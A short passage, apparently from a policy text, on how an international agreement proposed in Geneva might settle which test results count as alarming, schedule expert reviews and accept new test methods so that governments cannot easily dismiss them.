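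Geneva suggests that such an agreement should settle which results count, which would be alarming, and when the experts will meet again to revise their conclusions. It should also allow for new test methods, so that neither side can reject an alarming result because it came from a slightly different test. A government that wants to race could still send experts who find fault with every test, but it would at least have to explain why its own laboratory got the same result.
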